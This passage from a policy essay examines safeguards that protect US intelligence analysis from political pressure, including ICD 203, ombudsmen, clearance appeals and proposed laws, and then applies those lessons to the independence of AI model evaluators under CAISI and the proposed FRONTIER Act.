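Publishing results is one of several safeguards that can protect an assessment from pressure by the leaders who receive it. American intelligence agencies have had most of the others for years, and leaders have tested nearly all of them since 2025.

### Rules for analysts

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress told the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and "independent of political considerations". ODNI set rules for this in 2007, revised them in 2015 and approved them again in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence agencies' public website.

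ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out these rules. It forbids analysts to let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments, which is hard to enforce because nobody can observe the influence. The rules on wording are easier to check. Analysts must express probability with terms from a fixed list, in which "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. "Possibly" isn't on the list, so "possibly within a year", the distorted wording in the missile example, would break the rules.

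Analysts should also state how a major judgment differs from the last published one, and what new information or reasoning changed it. Under such a rule, Helms would have had to explain in the September 1969 estimate why the agencies had ruled out a Soviet first-strike aim in June but no longer did. The rule doesn't help when an analyst slants the first assessment of a subject, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.

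Each agency grades its own reports against the directive, and an ODNI deputy director runs a wider review and prepares the findings for Congress. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questioned whether the grading scale was reliable or valid. If two graders can give the same report different scores, a low score doesn't prove bias.

Leaders have used the analytic standards against analysts. The CIA cited objectivity when it retracted or revised 19 reports in 2026. ODNI said in a fact sheet that Gabbard's team had found that a draft of the agencies' four-yearly report on global trends violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards". The draft may well have had faults, but ODNI also blamed the "deep state" in the fact sheet, which suggests that the review was not neutral. Nothing in the directive prevents a director from applying the standards this way.

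### Footnotes and rival teams

Under Directive 203, analysts should bring significant disagreements, such as a dispute between two agencies, to the reader's attention. Dissent has survived best when the dissenters did not work for the director they disagreed with. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the judgment that Helms deleted, and the same bureau and the Energy Department recorded their doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes. Neither dissent changed the majority's view, and the public version of the Iraq estimate did not identify the dissenters. Analysts who disagree with their own director are in a weaker position. The CIA analysts who estimated enemy strength in Vietnam at nearly 500,000 could do little once Helms had settled the dispute with the military.

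A rival team can challenge an assessment more fully than a dissenting footnote can, but Team B, which was filled with hawks, showed that whoever picks the members can determine the conclusion. The directive makes a milder form of competition routine by requiring analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations in their own reports. This leaves no separate team to stack, but the analysts who write up the alternative have usually already rejected it.

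### Complaints and clearances

An analyst who thinks someone has distorted a report can go to an ombudsman. ODNI's ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate, start inquiries and make recommendations, but can't change a report. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they think these won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombudsman reports to the same deputy director who oversees the grading of reports.

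Ombudsmen have been better at describing problems than at fixing them. The CIA's ombudsman recorded the "hammering" over Iraq and al-Qaeda in 2002 only after the questioning had happened. In 2021, ODNI's ombudsman criticized the agencies' work on foreign election threats. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reports that the ombudsman found CIA officials had downplayed intelligence on Chinese interference because they opposed the president's policies. If so, the office was willing to fault analysts as well as leaders. The agencies' joint conclusion about China was still in place in 2026, though that may be because it was right.

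Formal complaints to an inspector general have a similar record. Sam Adams's complaint about the count of enemy forces in Vietnam failed. The Central Command analysts' complaint led to a large investigation, which found bad management but no intentional distortion.

Complaining can also put an analyst's security clearance at risk. Curlee explains that the law lets whistleblowers appeal the loss of a clearance to a panel, but that the agency head can ignore what the panel finds.

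### Telling Congress and the public

U.S. intelligence agencies give Congress a public threat assessment every year. According to The Standing's *Gabbard's 2026 threat assessment drops climate and foreign election-interference analysis* (2026), an unsigned entry in an online tracker, the March 2026 edition left out the climate analysis that earlier editions included. Gabbard had already gutted the office that covered climate. She also told lawmakers that the agencies had found no foreign threats to the coming midterm elections.

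She may have been right about the elections, and a new administration can reasonably change priorities. So a duty to report doesn't determine what goes into the report, but it does help outsiders notice an omission, because they can compare each edition with the last.

Publication has the same benefit, but it also gives leaders more reason to interfere, as the fight over the Vietnam troop count suggests. Publishing an estimate several years later might avoid some of this interference, since the leader who wanted a particular answer would no longer need it.

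### Who runs the safeguards

Most of these protections depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. The director of national intelligence can rewrite the rules in Directive 203, supervises the boss of the ombudsman who handles complaints and, under an executive order, has government-wide authority over security clearances. As director, Gabbard therefore had power over the livelihoods of people who complained.

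Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes how the administration removed senior officials, revoked clearances and reorganized offices without changing any related law.

Moving a safeguard outside the hierarchy creates a different problem, because outsiders can have more trouble getting information. The nuclear safety board has a legal right to information, but the Energy Department still turned down eight of its requests in six months. Gates's warning about analysts who are too distant to have influence also applies to watchdogs. An internal ombudsman may hear about a problem while there is still time to fix the draft, whereas managers are likely to be careful around someone who reports to Congress.

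### Curlee's proposals

In July 2026 Curlee proposed several laws that would move some of this control to Congress.

| Proposal | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Put the analytic standards into law. Anyone who recalls or substantially revises a report must give written reasons, inform the intelligence committees and preserve dissents | A director can usually write plausible reasons |
| Give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct line to the committees | Directive 203 promises analysts an informal, confidential process, and some won't want politicians to hear their complaints |
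| Notify Congress in writing when someone removes the head of the National Intelligence Council or one of its senior officers, and have the ombudsman review the removal | The review comes after the person has gone |
| Put the originating office and date on every intelligence document released to the public | Readers still can't see what the White House left out |
| Make the clearance panel's findings binding, and ban revocations that punish protected activity or hit former officials in bulk | Presidents claim constitutional control over clearances |

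The constitutional objection is serious but probably not decisive. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that authority over security clearances comes mainly from the president's own constitutional powers, but it left some room for Congress to legislate.

Several proposals also assume that the committees will object to what they learn, but when the CIA announced its retractions, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee praised them. Curlee herself doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and hopes only to "increase the friction". She also wants a public accounting like the Senate's 1975 Church Committee inquiry into intelligence abuses, because she thinks no law can restore officers' trust.

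Binding appeals of security clearance decisions would probably help most, because they would make it safer for an analyst to resist interference. The other proposals mainly make interference easier to see.

### Bills for AI evaluators

CAISI has even less protection, because no law sets out its duties. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the center to stop publishing. The center's acting director also heads NIST, its parent institute, according to ABC News.

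The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0 in June 2026, would put the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, compared with up to $10 million appropriated for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

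The bill also orders a study of moving the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and a poor recent record with its own safety board, and the War Department wants to use the models. Any department with enough expertise to house the center is likely to have a stake in its findings.

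A second approach is to license private auditors. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI certify them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

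Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would still choose its verifier, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial. But a verifier could lose its license if a model it had cleared turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended a fix. The old Gujarat system rarely imposed such a penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy, an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

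The FRONTIER Act protects less against political pressure than against industry pressure. Verifiers must show their independence from the AI industry, but the bill's licensing criteria don't mention independence from the government. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers and decide whether to act on their warnings. Congress would receive every suspension order, but if the secretary ignored a warning, there would be no order to send. State attorneys general who opted in might receive some of the referrals, so at least those would also be on record outside the federal government.

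The bill also defines protection as acceptable when it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would therefore have to judge benefits as well as risk, which gives anyone who wants a favorable verdict a second judgment to try to influence.

Both bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill after the House sent it to two committees on July 23. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described talks among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a separate bipartisan bill. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell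 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The Democrats' victory in November makes a stronger law more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. President Trump could still veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto favors lighter rules. On Hashim's early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, 11 and 29 short of the number needed to override a veto if every member voted.

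### Repeatable tests and secret programs

Rival teams should work better for assessing AI models than they did for assessing Soviet intentions, because a second team can repeat the first team's test. Suppose the two teams get 21 and 27 passes out of 40, as in the earlier example. If each team attempts each task once, luck could produce a gap that large up to about one time in six. If each team attempts each task ten times, luck would produce a gap that large in the average scores less than once in 10,000 times. The teams could then compare their logs to find out what one had done differently.

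Written standards and recorded dissent also suit this kind of testing. Evaluators could write down the threshold, the tasks and the amount of elicitation before they start, and explain any later change. An ombudsman would be more useful for tests that nobody ran, since a second team can't repeat those.

A classified program would remove several of these protections. Nobody outside the program could compare published scores. Private verifiers would need clearances, which the government could revoke after an unwelcome verdict. Even an evaluator who won a binding appeal might regain the clearance but not access to that program. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't replace these protections, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

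Standards, dissents and a second team can work in secret, but only if someone outside the program reads the results. Congress could require that cleared members receive both teams' scores and any dissent directly from the evaluators. The second team would need its own copy of the model and a budget from another department. That separation helps but doesn't guarantee independence. In 2002 the Energy Department's analysts had their own experts and worked for a different cabinet secretary, but their department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.
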